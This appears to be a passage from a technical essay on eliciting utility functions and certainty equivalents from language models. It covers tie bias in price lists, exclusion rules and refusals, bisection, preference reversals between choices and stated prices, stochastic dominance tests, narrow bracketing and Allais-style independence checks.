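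The interval covers nearly the whole gap between 9 and 10 because the answers are consistent with a switch anywhere in that gap, and more repeats would not narrow it. A mildly risk-averse model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.3 would give the same answers as the expected-value maximiser. A model that gives mixed answers near the switch can be easier to measure. GLM-5.2 also scored 9.50, but its interval was only 9.35 to 9.65, which implies that its answers near the switch were mixed.

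A finer list of sure amounts reduces the bias. Mikaelson and colleagues use 41 amounts for their dollar gambles, spaced at 2.5% of the expected value, so the same tie rule would bias the estimate by only 1.25% of the expected value. One could also remove the tie by changing the lottery. If it paid 21 tokens or nothing, its expected value would be 10.5, and an expected-value maximiser would switch between 10 and 11, so the estimate would be right even with a list of whole numbers.

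### The half-token bias in a fractile chain

Suppose an experimenter builds a fractile chain for this expected-value maximiser, offering sure amounts only in whole tokens. The first measured certainty equivalent is 9.5 instead of 10, and the next two lotteries use 9.5 as a prize. An even chance of 0 or 9.5 has an expected value of 4.75, so the model gambles when offered 4 and takes the sure amount when offered 5, which gives a measured certainty equivalent of 4.5. An even chance of 9.5 or 20 has an expected value of 14.75 and a measured certainty equivalent of 14.5.

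| Assigned utility | Correct amount | Measured amount | Slope of the curve up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.050 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 14.5 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 (fixed) | 0.045 |

This agent's true utility function is a straight line, but the measured one is slightly concave. A power function fitted to the three measured points has an exponent of about 0.92 instead of 1. The agent looks mildly risk-averse because of the rule for ties and because the list uses whole numbers.

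The crossed-gamble check does not detect the problem. An even chance of 4.5 or 14.5 has an expected value of 9.5, so the model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10. This gives a certainty equivalent of 9.5, which matches the chain.

The rounding is easier to see after a third round. The seven points are 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 9.5, 11.5, 14.5 and 17.5, so the gaps are 2 or 3 tokens when they should all be 2.5. The experimenter should therefore use smaller steps between sure amounts as the lotteries narrow, for example by using the same number of sure amounts for each lottery.

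### Measurements that fail

Mikaelson and colleagues apply three exclusion rules before they combine results. They call one model's answers in one setting a cell. One rule excludes a cell if the share of sure choices falls by more than both 5 percentage points and 2.25 standard errors from one sure amount to the next higher one. With 50 answers at each amount, a cell whose share falls from 60% to 40% would pass, but one whose share falls from 60% to 36% would not.

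This rule can make a large difference to the results. When Mikaelson and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that its tokens would determine how strongly another AI was steered towards helpful behaviour, the model's estimate moved by about 4.1 tokens, the largest shift in that experiment. They discarded the result because the choice curve was not monotone. In a comparison of older and newer models from seven families, 16 of the older models' 147 cells failed the checks, compared with 6 of 147 for the newer models. Averages over the remaining cells therefore describe only the settings in which models behaved coherently enough to measure.

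Another rule excludes a cell if the estimate lands at either end of the list. The lottery over 0 and 20 tokens is worth exactly 5 tokens, the lowest amount offered, to an agent with u = √x. An agent only slightly more risk-averse would take the sure amount every time, which shows that its certainty equivalent is below 5. Excluding such cells pulls the average towards the middle of the list. A list with a wider range would solve the problem. Otherwise, the experimenter can report the bound.

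The last rule excludes models that choose the lowest sure amount over the lottery or the lottery over the highest sure amount, treating either choice as a failure to do the task. This is justified if the list runs from the lottery's worst payoff to its best, since nobody should prefer a sure 0 to a chance of 20. It isn't justified if the list runs from 5 to 15, because a cautious agent can reasonably prefer a sure 5.

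### Refusals and answers off the menu

A refusal provides no information about which option the model prefers. Counting it as a choice of the sure amount would make the model look risk-averse only because it refused to answer.

Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because it refused so often. It refused every time in some settings where it was choosing for itself, and up to 33% of the time on bare gambles with no story attached. A safety filter blocked the answers without returning a reason. Claude Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls.

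Refusals also upset the balance between the two orders. In a task about how much autonomy an AI should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. About nine in ten of the remaining answers would therefore come from the order with the sure option first, and any order bias would again affect the estimate. An analyst can estimate a certainty equivalent for each order separately, but the gamble-first estimate would rest on very few answers.

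Giving a range is safer when a model refuses some of the choices. Suppose that at one sure amount a model takes the money 20 times, gambles 15 times and refuses 15 times. The sure option gets 57% of the valid answers. It would have got 40% if all the refusals had been gambles, and 70% if they had all been sure choices, so the refusals alone could move the switch point to either side of this amount. Asking again until the model answers would hide the problem, because it selects the sessions in which the model made a choice.

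Some answers are harder to classify. In a choice between two pension funds, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a blend of both would probably be best, then picked the safe fund because it had to choose one. If a model will only choose the blend, the answer counts as missing data. Other answers contradict their own explanations. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model playing an assigned persona, wrote that it would prefer $14 today to $280 in 19 days and then answered "later". Experimenters should decide in advance to use the final answer and count such conflicts separately.

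### Bisection

A price list uses most of its calls on amounts far from the switch point. Bisection avoids this by halving the possible range with each question. Starting from 0 to 20 tokens, five questions narrow the range to 0.625 tokens. With ten repeats and a majority vote at each step, this takes 50 calls, compared with 550 for the price list. The seven lotteries of a three-round chain would take 350 calls instead of 3,850.

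Bisection also reduces the tie bias. The first question offers 10, and the expected-value maximiser takes the sure amount, so the search continues below 10. It then chooses the gamble over 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375. The midpoint of the remaining gap is 9.69, and further questions would bring it closer to 10. Echenique and Prasad warn that people might exaggerate early answers to get better offers later, but a model in a fresh session has no information that later offers depend on its answer.

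The main weakness is that a search cannot return to a half of the range it has discarded. If each of five single answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least one is wrong in about 41% of searches. Majority votes make this much less likely, but they do not help if the choice curve rises, falls and rises again, because the search finds only one of the crossings. Mikaelson and colleagues' test for reversals needs answers across the whole list.

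A search can also end in a narrow range without locating the model's indifference point that precisely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports a search for the sum that Qwen3-4B would accept after 160 days in place of $47 today, which ended between $924 and $925. At both amounts the model wrote that it would prefer the $47 today, but at $925 its final answer was "later". An experimenter could repeat the question at $850 and $1,000 to check whether the model's answer really switches near $925.

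### Asking for a price

The easiest method is to ask the model for the amount directly. *Artificial Finance* (2025) did this for delayed payments by asking models to fill in the sum in one year that would be as attractive as $100 now. It asked each model 14 survey questions in one session, so earlier answers could influence later ones. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff for which people usually offer only a small sum. They warn that a cautious-looking answer does not show that a model reached it the way people do.

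Asking a model to state its price for a lottery avoids the need for a grid of sure amounts and the problem of ties between options. If the lottery's expected value is 10, an expected-value maximiser can answer 10. But the stated price is useful for building a utility function only if it equals the sure amount at which the model would stop choosing the lottery.

The prices people put on gambles often fail this test. In experiments dating back to Lichtenstein and Slovic in the early 1970s, subjects compared a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 both have an expected value of $8. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. If the prices were certainty equivalents, this would be inconsistent for anyone who prefers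 more money to less, because the gamble she prefers must have the higher certainty equivalent. Collins and James (2015) recount that the pattern persisted when Grether and Plott changed the method in 1979, although Cox and Grether later made it less common.

### Preference reversals in four models

In 2026, a researcher ran a preregistered version of this test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The test used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier option. In some pairs the expected values were nearly equal, and in others one was modestly higher. Eight further pairs tested dominance, with one gamble plainly better than the other.

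For every pair of gambles, the researcher asked each model in separate sessions which gamble it preferred, what selling price it would put on the first, and what selling price it would put on the second. One prompt format gave probabilities as decimals, another gave them as fractions in bullet points, and a third described the choice in terms of ownership. Each model ran at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and answered every question ten times, for a total of 25,920 calls.

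Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the chance that a randomly drawn price for the safer gamble is higher than one for the riskier gamble. (Prices within 25 cents of each other count as ties and are split evenly.) The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher, and the second covers the reverse. With c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, the rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

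The averages over the four models, with probabilities as decimals, were:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lowest inconsistency compatible with the observed shares | 34.2% | 27.1% |

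All four models were more consistent at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.7 improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least, with DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in between.

The total rate is hard to interpret because a model that answered at random would score 50%. The last row of the table is easier to interpret. It gives the average of |c − v|, the disagreement that would remain if choices and prices were paired as favourably as possible. But with only ten answers per question, chance alone makes this average positive, and a model that answered at random would score roughly 16%.

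The direction of the reversals is more convincing. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the average of c − v, in which random errors tend to cancel. The models chose the safer gamble more often than they priced it higher, by 29 percentage points at the lowest reasoning setting and 20 points at the highest. More reasoning therefore removed only about a third of the systematic disagreement between choices and prices.

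Choices and prices seldom disagreed on the eight dominance pairs, so the models could compare gambles when one was plainly better. Disagreements arose mainly when the models had to weigh a higher probability against a larger prize. Broken output can't explain the results, since the models never fully refused and gave only nine unreadable answers. The order of the gambles was exactly balanced.

Longer answers may explain some of the improvement, since the average answer grew from 47 to 452 tokens of text at the highest setting. But Gemini became more consistent even though its answers got slightly shorter, from 52 tokens to 48.

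The cause of the reversals is unclear. A question about price may draw attention to the prizes, which are also in dollars, while a choice may draw attention to the chance of winning. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal. Or different prompts may trigger different ways of answering, each coherent by itself. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

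### What the reversals imply for a chain

A chain built from stated prices can be internally consistent and still predict choices badly. Suppose a model states the expected value when asked for a price, but chooses like the agent with u = √x. It prices an even chance of $100 or nothing at $50, and the next two lotteries at $25 and $75. It then prices the crossed lottery over $25 and $75 at $50, as consistency requires. These prices imply a linear utility function, but in a direct choice the model would take a sure $30 over the first lottery.

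Mixing the methods is no safer, because if the first point comes from choices and the next two from prices, a bend in the curve may reflect only the change of question. We can't estimate the size of this error from the four models' results, because a fractile chain uses 50-50 lotteries, while the reversals came from pairs of gambles with different chances of winning. A stated price is still useful as a first guess for the centre of a price list.

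Certainty equivalents from price lists may also disagree with direct choices between lotteries. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) had people make 16 direct choices between options and value 12 options with price lists. Subjects mostly chose the low-risk lotteries, but their price lists gave higher certainty equivalents on average for the high-risk ones. The experiment on the four models tested only stated prices, so it doesn't show whether models follow the same pattern. One could test this by measuring certainty equivalents for a safer and a riskier gamble with separate lists of single choices, then having the model choose between the two directly.

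## Checking choices for stochastic dominance

The four models that reversed their preferences between choices and prices rarely did so when one gamble was plainly better than the other. Stochastic dominance defines "plainly better" exactly. Every increasing utility function ranks a dominant gamble above the one it dominates, so an experimenter can use such pairs to test whether any increasing utility function could fit an agent before trying to measure one.

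### First-order dominance

One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a higher chance for some level. Textbooks usually write this with the cumulative distribution function F(x), the chance that a lottery pays x or less. Lottery A dominates lottery B if F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x, with a strict inequality somewhere. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) works instead with the chance of getting each prize or more, which is easier to check by hand:

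| Payoff | Chance in A | Chance in B | This much or more in A | This much or more in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| $50 | 30% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| $100 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

A is never worse than B in the last two columns, so it dominates B. B would still pay more than A 26% of the time if the two lotteries were drawn independently.

To see why every agent with an increasing utility function prefers A, list the payoffs in rising order as z₁ to z_M and let Sᵢ be the chance of getting zᵢ or more. The agent is certain of at least u(z₁), has a chance S₂ of gaining the step from u(z₁) to u(z₂), and so on up the list:

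EU = u(z₁) + S₂[u(z₂) − u(z₁)] + … + S_M[u(z_M) − u(z_{M−1})].

Every step is positive when u is increasing. The dominating lottery's Sᵢ is at least as large as the other lottery's at every step and larger at one or more, so its expected utility is higher. Here A's advantage is 0.1[u(50) − u(0)] + 0.1[u(100) − u(50)], which simplifies to 0.1[u(100) − u(0)] and is positive whatever the curvature of u between $0 and $100.

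No increasing utility function can therefore explain an agent that reliably chooses B, and trying a more flexible curve won't help. Only pairs in which one lottery dominates the other can show this. If neither dominates, each offers the better chance of reaching some payoff level, and an agent that cares almost exclusively about reaching that level will prefer that lottery.

The test assumes that the agent wants more of the payoff, which is reasonable for dollars but less obvious for invented tokens. A model that places no value on tokens might choose B half the time, and the right conclusion would be that tokens have no utility for it.

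### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance covers pairs in which one lottery is safer but not better at every payoff level. Lottery C second-order dominates lottery D if, for every amount x, the area under C's cumulative distribution up to x is no larger than the area under D's, and for some x it is smaller. This area equals the expected shortfall below x, which is the average amount by which the payoff falls short of x, counting payoffs of x or more as zero shortfall.

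Let C be an even chance of $40 or $60, and D an even chance of $20 or $80:

| x | F_C(x) | F_D(x) | Area under F_C up to x | Area under F_D up to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| $60 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| $80 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

Neither lottery first-order dominates the other, because C has the better chance of paying at least $40 and D has the better chance of paying at least $80. But C second-order dominates D, because the area under C's cumulative distribution up to any payoff is never larger than the area under D's.

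Every agent with an increasing, concave utility function finds C at least as good. On any finite set of payoffs, such a function is a constant plus a sum of pieces, each of which rises in a straight line up to some amount x and is flat afterwards. The expected value of a piece is its slope times the difference between x and the expected shortfall below x. C's expected shortfall is no larger at any x, so C does at least as well on every piece.

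An agent can prefer D and still be consistent. If its utility function is u = x², C has an expected utility of 2,600 and D has 3,400, so it should choose D. A second-order "violation" shows only that the agent's utility function, if it has one, is not concave over the range of the prizes. Bruner (2008) cites experiments in which people appear to violate both kinds of dominance, but considers the evidence confounded.

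Second-order pairs can be used to check a fractile curve. If the chain gives a concave curve between $20 and $80, the agent has to choose C over D. If the curve is convex there, as it was for the monkeys at small amounts of juice, the agent has to choose D. The experimenter can test each part of the curve separately by moving the pair up and down the scale, and none of these questions include a sure amount.

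This check would help with the expected-value maximiser whose chain was slightly concave because of its rule for ties. That agent is indifferent between an even chance of 8 or 12 tokens and an even chance of 4 or 16, so its answers should depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. An agent whose function is really concave should favour the narrower gamble in both orders, although the difference in utility may be too small to detect if its answers are very noisy.

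The fitted curve doesn't always reveal such a conflict. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) fits a flexible function to noisy choices but requires it to be increasing and concave throughout. These constraints stabilize the estimate when the data are sparse, but they also guarantee a concave result even when the agent keeps choosing D.

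### Building the test pairs

The quickest way to make a first-order pair is to take any lottery and raise one prize, or move some probability from a lower prize to a higher one. Such transparent pairs catch an agent that answers at random or has misunderstood the task, but they test little else. An agent that always picks the lottery with the largest prize passes every pair in which the experimenter raised the top prize, so some pairs should improve only the lowest prize and others only the probabilities.

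A question with many possible answers can also test for dominance. Suppose an agent has $30 to spend on tickets for a coin toss. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 40 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails costs 60 cents. An agent that buys 15 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets has an even chance of $15 or $40. It could have had the same lottery for $25 by buying 40 heads tickets and 15 tails tickets, and spent the other $5 on more tickets. Buying more tails tickets than heads tickets always violates dominance in this way. An agent that chose at random among all divisions of its budget, each equally likely, would do so 40% of the time. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) derives the exact conditions for violations in such tasks and compares how often people violate dominance under different methods of measuring risk preferences.

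Certainty equivalents must also obey dominance. An even chance of $20 or $100 is better than a sure $20 and worse than a sure $100, so its certainty equivalent must lie between the two. A price list can detect a violation only if it includes amounts outside that range. The certainty equivalent must also rise when a prize rises. For the agent with u = √x, raising the lower prize from $0 to $20 increases the certainty equivalent from $25 to about $52.

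The change to the lottery has to be large enough to show up in the list. Raising the top prize of the 20-token lottery to 21 tokens moves an expected-value maximiser's certainty equivalent by only half a token, which a list with whole-token steps can miss. A fractile chain by itself provides no evidence of whether the agent respects dominance if each search is confined to the interval between the two prizes, because the points then come out in the right order whatever the agent answers.

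### Dominance that is hard to see

People rarely choose a dominated gamble when the dominance is obvious, but the psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a way to make most of them do it. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) explains his method. It starts with a gamble that pays £96 with probability 0.90 and £12 with probability 0.10. Splitting the lower branch so that half of it pays £14 produces a slightly better gamble, G+. Splitting 0.05 off the original gamble's upper branch, and paying £90 instead of £96 on that part, produces a slightly worse one, G−.

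| Payoff | Chance in G+ | Chance in G− | This much or more in G+ | This much or more in G− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| £14 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| £90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| £96 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

G+ dominates G− because the recipe improved G+ and worsened G−. But G+ has two poor prizes and one good one, while G− has one poor prize and two good ones. In an online experiment, 68% of participants chose G−, and 71% made the same mistake with a second pair that used different numbers.

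Another group saw the same two gambles with their branches split further, so that the probabilities lined up. G+ now paid £96 on 17 of the 20 tickets, and £96, £14 and £12 on the other three. G− paid £96 on the same 17 tickets, and £90, £12 and £12 on the other three. The chance of winning each prize was unchanged, yet only 18% chose the dominated gamble.

Birnbaum suggests that people weigh the branches they see, so splitting a branch increases its total weight. For example, a toy agent might weight each branch in proportion to the square root of its probability and value a gamble at the weighted average of its prizes. This agent values G+ at about £69 and G− at about £77, so it chooses G−, the dominated gamble. In the split form, it values G+ at £72.70 and G− at £71.57, so it chooses G+. No utility function over amounts of money can describe this agent, because its preference depends on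 how the gambles are split into branches.

Quispe-Torreblanca and her co-authors trained participants with an animation that switched back and forth between the two forms, but violations fell by only 11 percentage points. They also asked some participants which gamble was more likely to yield a better outcome. Almost everyone named the gamble they had chosen, including those who had chosen G−. So the people who chose G− seem to have misjudged which gamble was better, rather than having a taste for dominated gambles.

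An experimenter could ask a language model the same two kinds of question. In one session the model would choose between the gambles, and in another it would calculate each gamble's chance of paying at least £14 and at least £96. A model that calculates these chances correctly but still chooses G− fails differently from one that miscalculates them. Birnbaum's numbers may well be in the model's training data, but the experimenter can use the recipe to generate as many new pairs as needed.

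### Slips and systematic violations

A random chooser passes a two-option question half the time, so one correct answer is very weak evidence that an agent respects dominance. The chance of a random chooser passing eight different pairs in a row is only 1 in 256. Repeating a single pair instead helps estimate the violation rate on that pair. If ten repeats produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on that rate is still 26%. The bound falls to about 6% after 50 repeats without a violation, and to 1% after about 300.

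A few violations need not count against a utility function. People make the same risky choice again only about 75–85% of the time on average, according to a figure that Chen and Liu cite, and random utility models allow for this. How many slips to expect depends on the pair. Take the agent with u = √x and logistic noise, as in the earlier examples:

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses B over A | 27% | 5% |
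| Chooses G− over G+ | 49% | 48% |

Even with modest noise, the agent chooses the worse gamble in the hidden pair nearly half the time, because the two gambles are almost equally good. A violation rate of 45% on such a pair is therefore not evidence of incoherence, but a rate reliably above 50% is, because noise of this kind never makes the worse option the more likely choice. Showing that a model's true rate exceeds 50% usually takes about 50 repeats if that rate is 70%, and nearly 800 if it is 55%.

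Comparing the two forms of Birnbaum's gambles avoids much of this difficulty. Splitting the branches doesn't change the payoffs or their probabilities, so the utility gap is the same in both forms. Noise that depends only on this gap would produce the same violation rate in both, so it can't explain a rate of 68% in one and 18% in the other.

Repeats also make it possible to estimate slips directly. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues assume that a share p of people truly prefer the dominated gamble, and that everyone gives the wrong answer for their own preference with probability e, independently each time. For two presentations of the same pair,

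P(two violations) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

P(one violation) = 2e(1 − e).

In a control group of 402 people, 95 switched between the presentations, which gives an error rate of about 14%. Another 219 violated dominance both times, which gives p ≈ 0.72. The raw violation rate was 66%, so slips made systematic violations look less common than they were. *Dominance and transitivity* uses a more general version with two error rates per choice problem, so that people with opposite preferences can slip at different rates. Estimating this version requires more than two presentations.

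The method doesn't transfer directly to a single language model, because it relies on differences between people, and fresh sessions with one prompt are all draws from the same distribution. It would be better to compare violation rates across pairs instead of across people. Suppose a model violates dominance in 20% of its answers over twenty pairs. If the rate is near 20% for every pair, the model is probably slipping. If it always fails the same four pairs and never fails the other sixteen, those four violations are systematic. Lowering the temperature should also reduce slips caused by random sampling and make systematic violations more frequent.

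### Dominated totals from separate choices

A set of choices can be dominated even when no single choice is. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to consider two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first decision, 84% chose the sure gain, and in the second, 87% chose the gamble.

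| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | +$240 | −$760 | 73% |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | +$250 | −$750 | 3% |

The popular pair leaves the chooser $10 worse off in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 86 other people to choose between the two totals directly, all of them chose the better one. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out that the two totals are about equally complex, so a dislike of complicated gambles can't explain the result. The subjects seem to have evaluated each decision separately, which is called narrow bracketing.

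In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the problem with real money and found that 28% of participants chose a dominated combination. They also proved that a narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions unless they have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their risk premium for a gamble stays the same when a sure amount is added.

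The agent with u = √x also makes choices that are dominated when combined. It values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25, so it prefers a sure $30. It values an even chance of $100 or $200 at about $146, so it prefers that gamble to a sure $140. Together, these choices give it an even chance of $130 or $230, while the opposite choices would have given it an even chance of $140 or $240. The agent loses $10 for certain, even though each choice was correct for its utility function.

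A language model that gets each question in a fresh session cannot coordinate its choices to avoid a dominated total, because neither session contains information about the other decision. A dominated total is therefore compatible with a stable utility function if that function applies to the amounts in one question and not to the agent's total winnings. Whoever pools the results is still worse off than they would have been with the dominating combination of choices. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) shows, for a general model of income from several sources, that dominance becomes easier to satisfy as the agent evaluates more of the sources jointly. For a language model, this suggests putting related decisions in the same prompt.

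An experimenter could test whether a model combines decisions it sees together by presenting them in separate sessions, then in one prompt, then as ready-made totals. Choosing the dominated pair in the shared prompt but the better total in the last version would be evidence of narrow bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) notes that designs like Tversky and Kahneman's can rule out joint evaluation but not narrow bracketing. An agent that gambles on the gain and takes the sure loss may have added up the totals, or it may prefer each of those options on its own.

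### Evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence on whether language models' choices respect stochastic dominance. Most of it comes from studies of something else, such as the preference-reversal experiment, which included eight plain pairs. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 focused on pairs in which the dominance is hidden, like Birnbaum's.

Buchanan and Foster report near-perfect monotonicity, but they define it as preferring options with a higher mean and a lower standard deviation, which is different from respecting first-order stochastic dominance. An even chance of $10 or $30 first-order dominates a sure $10, yet it has a higher standard deviation. An agent that scores options by their mean minus 1.5 standard deviations would score the gamble at 5 and the sure amount at 10, so it would take the sure $10.

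Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report the closest result on combined choices in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They asked models to choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of $1,000, and between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions were in the same prompt, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took both sure options in all of its runs.

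The first three models made the same choices as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students, but with these amounts those choices weren't dominated. Either pair of one sure option and one gamble adds up to an even chance of winning or losing $500. If the models would also have accepted a sure gain of $490, the other such pair would have dominated theirs by $10, but Bini and colleagues didn't ask. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The models were also told to keep the questions apart, so the result is little evidence of whether they could have combined them.

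### Agents that pass without a utility function

An agent can respect first-order dominance in every pair and still make choices that no expected-utility function can represent. Birnbaum (2006) notes that all rank-dependent models, including cumulative prospect theory, imply dominance. These models distort the probability of getting each prize or a better one, rather than the probability of each prize separately. They replace every Sᵢ in the formula from the dominance proof with w(Sᵢ), where w is an increasing function. A higher Sᵢ still means a higher w(Sᵢ), so the same proof applies.

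The crude rule from the fractile section, which values an even chance of two prizes at the lower prize plus a quarter of the gap, fits this pattern. An agent follows this rule if it values money in proportion to its amount and uses w(S) = S², because w(1/2) is then 1/4. Such an agent fails the crossed-gamble check, but it never chooses a first-order dominated lottery. It never chooses a second-order dominated one either, because this w always makes it averse to risk.

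The toy agent that weighs branches by the square roots of their probabilities does the opposite. It gives the two branches of a 50-50 lottery equal weight, so its fractile chain is perfectly straight and it passes the check on every crossed gamble, but it fails the choice between G+ and G−.

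## Testing the expected-utility assumptions behind the method

In addition to dominance, the fractile method requires the agent's choices to satisfy transitivity and independence. It also requires the agent to treat a stated 50% probability as one half.

### Where the assumptions enter

The assumptions start to matter when the chain uses a measured amount as a prize. In the square-root agent's chain, for example, $6.25 is the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $0 or $25, so it gets a utility of 1/4. Under the assumptions, $6.25 should then be exactly as good as a 25% chance of $100, but the agent was never offered that lottery.

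The agent finds $6.25 as good as an even chance of $0 or $25, and $25 as good as an even chance of $0 or $100. By independence, the second lottery can replace the $25 prize in the first, which gives a 25% chance of $100 overall. The experimenter can then infer by transitivity that the agent finds $6.25 as good as a 25% chance of $100.

One can test the inference by measuring the certainty equivalent of a 25% chance of $100 directly. Wakker and Deneffe note that the chained and direct answers must match for a perfect expected-utility maximiser, but may differ for other agents. The square-root agent's direct answer is $6.25, because 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 and 2.5² = 6.25, and this matches its chained answer.

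If the agent with the crude rule (the lower prize plus a quarter of the gap) weights a chance p of the better prize as p², it values a chance p of $100 at 100p² dollars, exactly as the square-root agent does. Lotteries that pay $100 or nothing therefore cannot distinguish the two agents. A test at the 3/4 point can, because the chain reaches that point through a lottery with two positive prizes. The crude agent's chain puts the point at $43.75, but the agent values a 75% chance of $100 at $56.25.

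Transitivity matters again when the experimenter uses the finished curve. If one lottery has a certainty equivalent of $25 and another $30, the curve implies that the agent will choose the second in a direct comparison, but an intransitive agent might choose the first.

### An agent that treats 50% as 42%

Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount, but gives the better prize in a 50-50 lottery a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5. It values such a lottery at the lower prize plus 42% of the gap:

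- An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $42.
- An even chance of $0 or $42 is worth 0.42 × 42 = $17.64.
- An even chance of $42 or $100 is worth 42 + 0.42 × 58 = $66.36.

The experimenter assigns utilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 to $17.64, $42 and $66.36. The curve through these points flattens as the amounts rise, and a power function fitted to them has an exponent of about 0.78. The agent values an extra dollar as much at $90 as at $10, yet the curve looks like the utility function of a mildly risk-averse agent.

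In the crossed-gamble check, the agent values an even chance of $17.64 or $66.36 at 17.64 + 0.42 × 48.72 = $38.10, but the chain implies a value of $42.

This happens with almost any misweighting of 50%, whatever the shape of the agent's value function. Measure value on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and let w be the weight on the better prize in a 50-50 lottery. The midpoint of the chain then has value w. The lower point has value w × w = w², and the upper one has value w + w(1 − w) = 2w − w². The crossed lottery is worth the lower value plus w times the gap:

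w² + w[(2w − w²) − w²] = 3w² − 2w³.

The agent passes the check if this equals w. The difference between the two is

w − (3w² − 2w³) = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w),

which is zero strictly between 0 and 1 only at w = 1/2. If w is below 1/2, the crossed lottery comes out too low, and if w is above 1/2, it comes out too high.

The check is not very sensitive. Near w = 1/2, the gap is about half as large as the distortion. An agent with w = 0.48 and linear value would miss the midpoint by $1 on a scale of $100, which a price list with $2.50 steps could easily fail to detect. Even for severe distortions, the gap never exceeds about 0.096 on the value scale, so it can look like the result of one wrong answer early in the chain.

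### The Allais pattern

An agent can weight 50% correctly and still misweight every other probability. Consider one that values money in proportion to its amount and uses the weighting function

w(p) = p^0.6 / (p^0.6 + (1 − p)^0.6).

Here w(1/2) is exactly 1/2, so the agent's fractile chain is a straight line and the agent passes every crossed-gamble check. But it treats a 5% chance as if it were nearly 15%, so it would pay up to about $14.60 for a 5% chance of $100.

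Testing independence at other probabilities requires other questions. The best-known ones go back to the economist Maurice Allais, who used them in 1953 to argue against expected utility. Here is a version with small amounts:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 33% chance of $100, 66% chance of $96, 1% chance of nothing | $96 for certain |
| Second choice | 33% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 34% chance of $96, otherwise nothing |

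The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $96 has become a 66% chance of nothing in both options. By independence, a change common to both options can't affect which one is better. If we set u(0) = 0, an agent that prefers the certain $96 must have

u(96) > 0.33u(100) + 0.66u(96),

and subtracting 0.66u(96) from both sides gives 0.34u(96) > 0.33u(100). It therefore has to choose option 2 again. In problems of this form, many people take the certain amount in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, which is called the Allais pattern. No utility function can explain both choices.

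The agent with the perfect fractile chain shows this pattern too. If it applies its weights to the chance of getting each prize or a better one, it values option 1 in the first choice at about $91.85 and takes the certain $96. In the second choice, it values the options at $39.53 and $38.57 and takes option 1. Its curve accurately describes how it values money, but predictions from that curve about its choices at other probabilities would often be wrong.

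### The trade-off method

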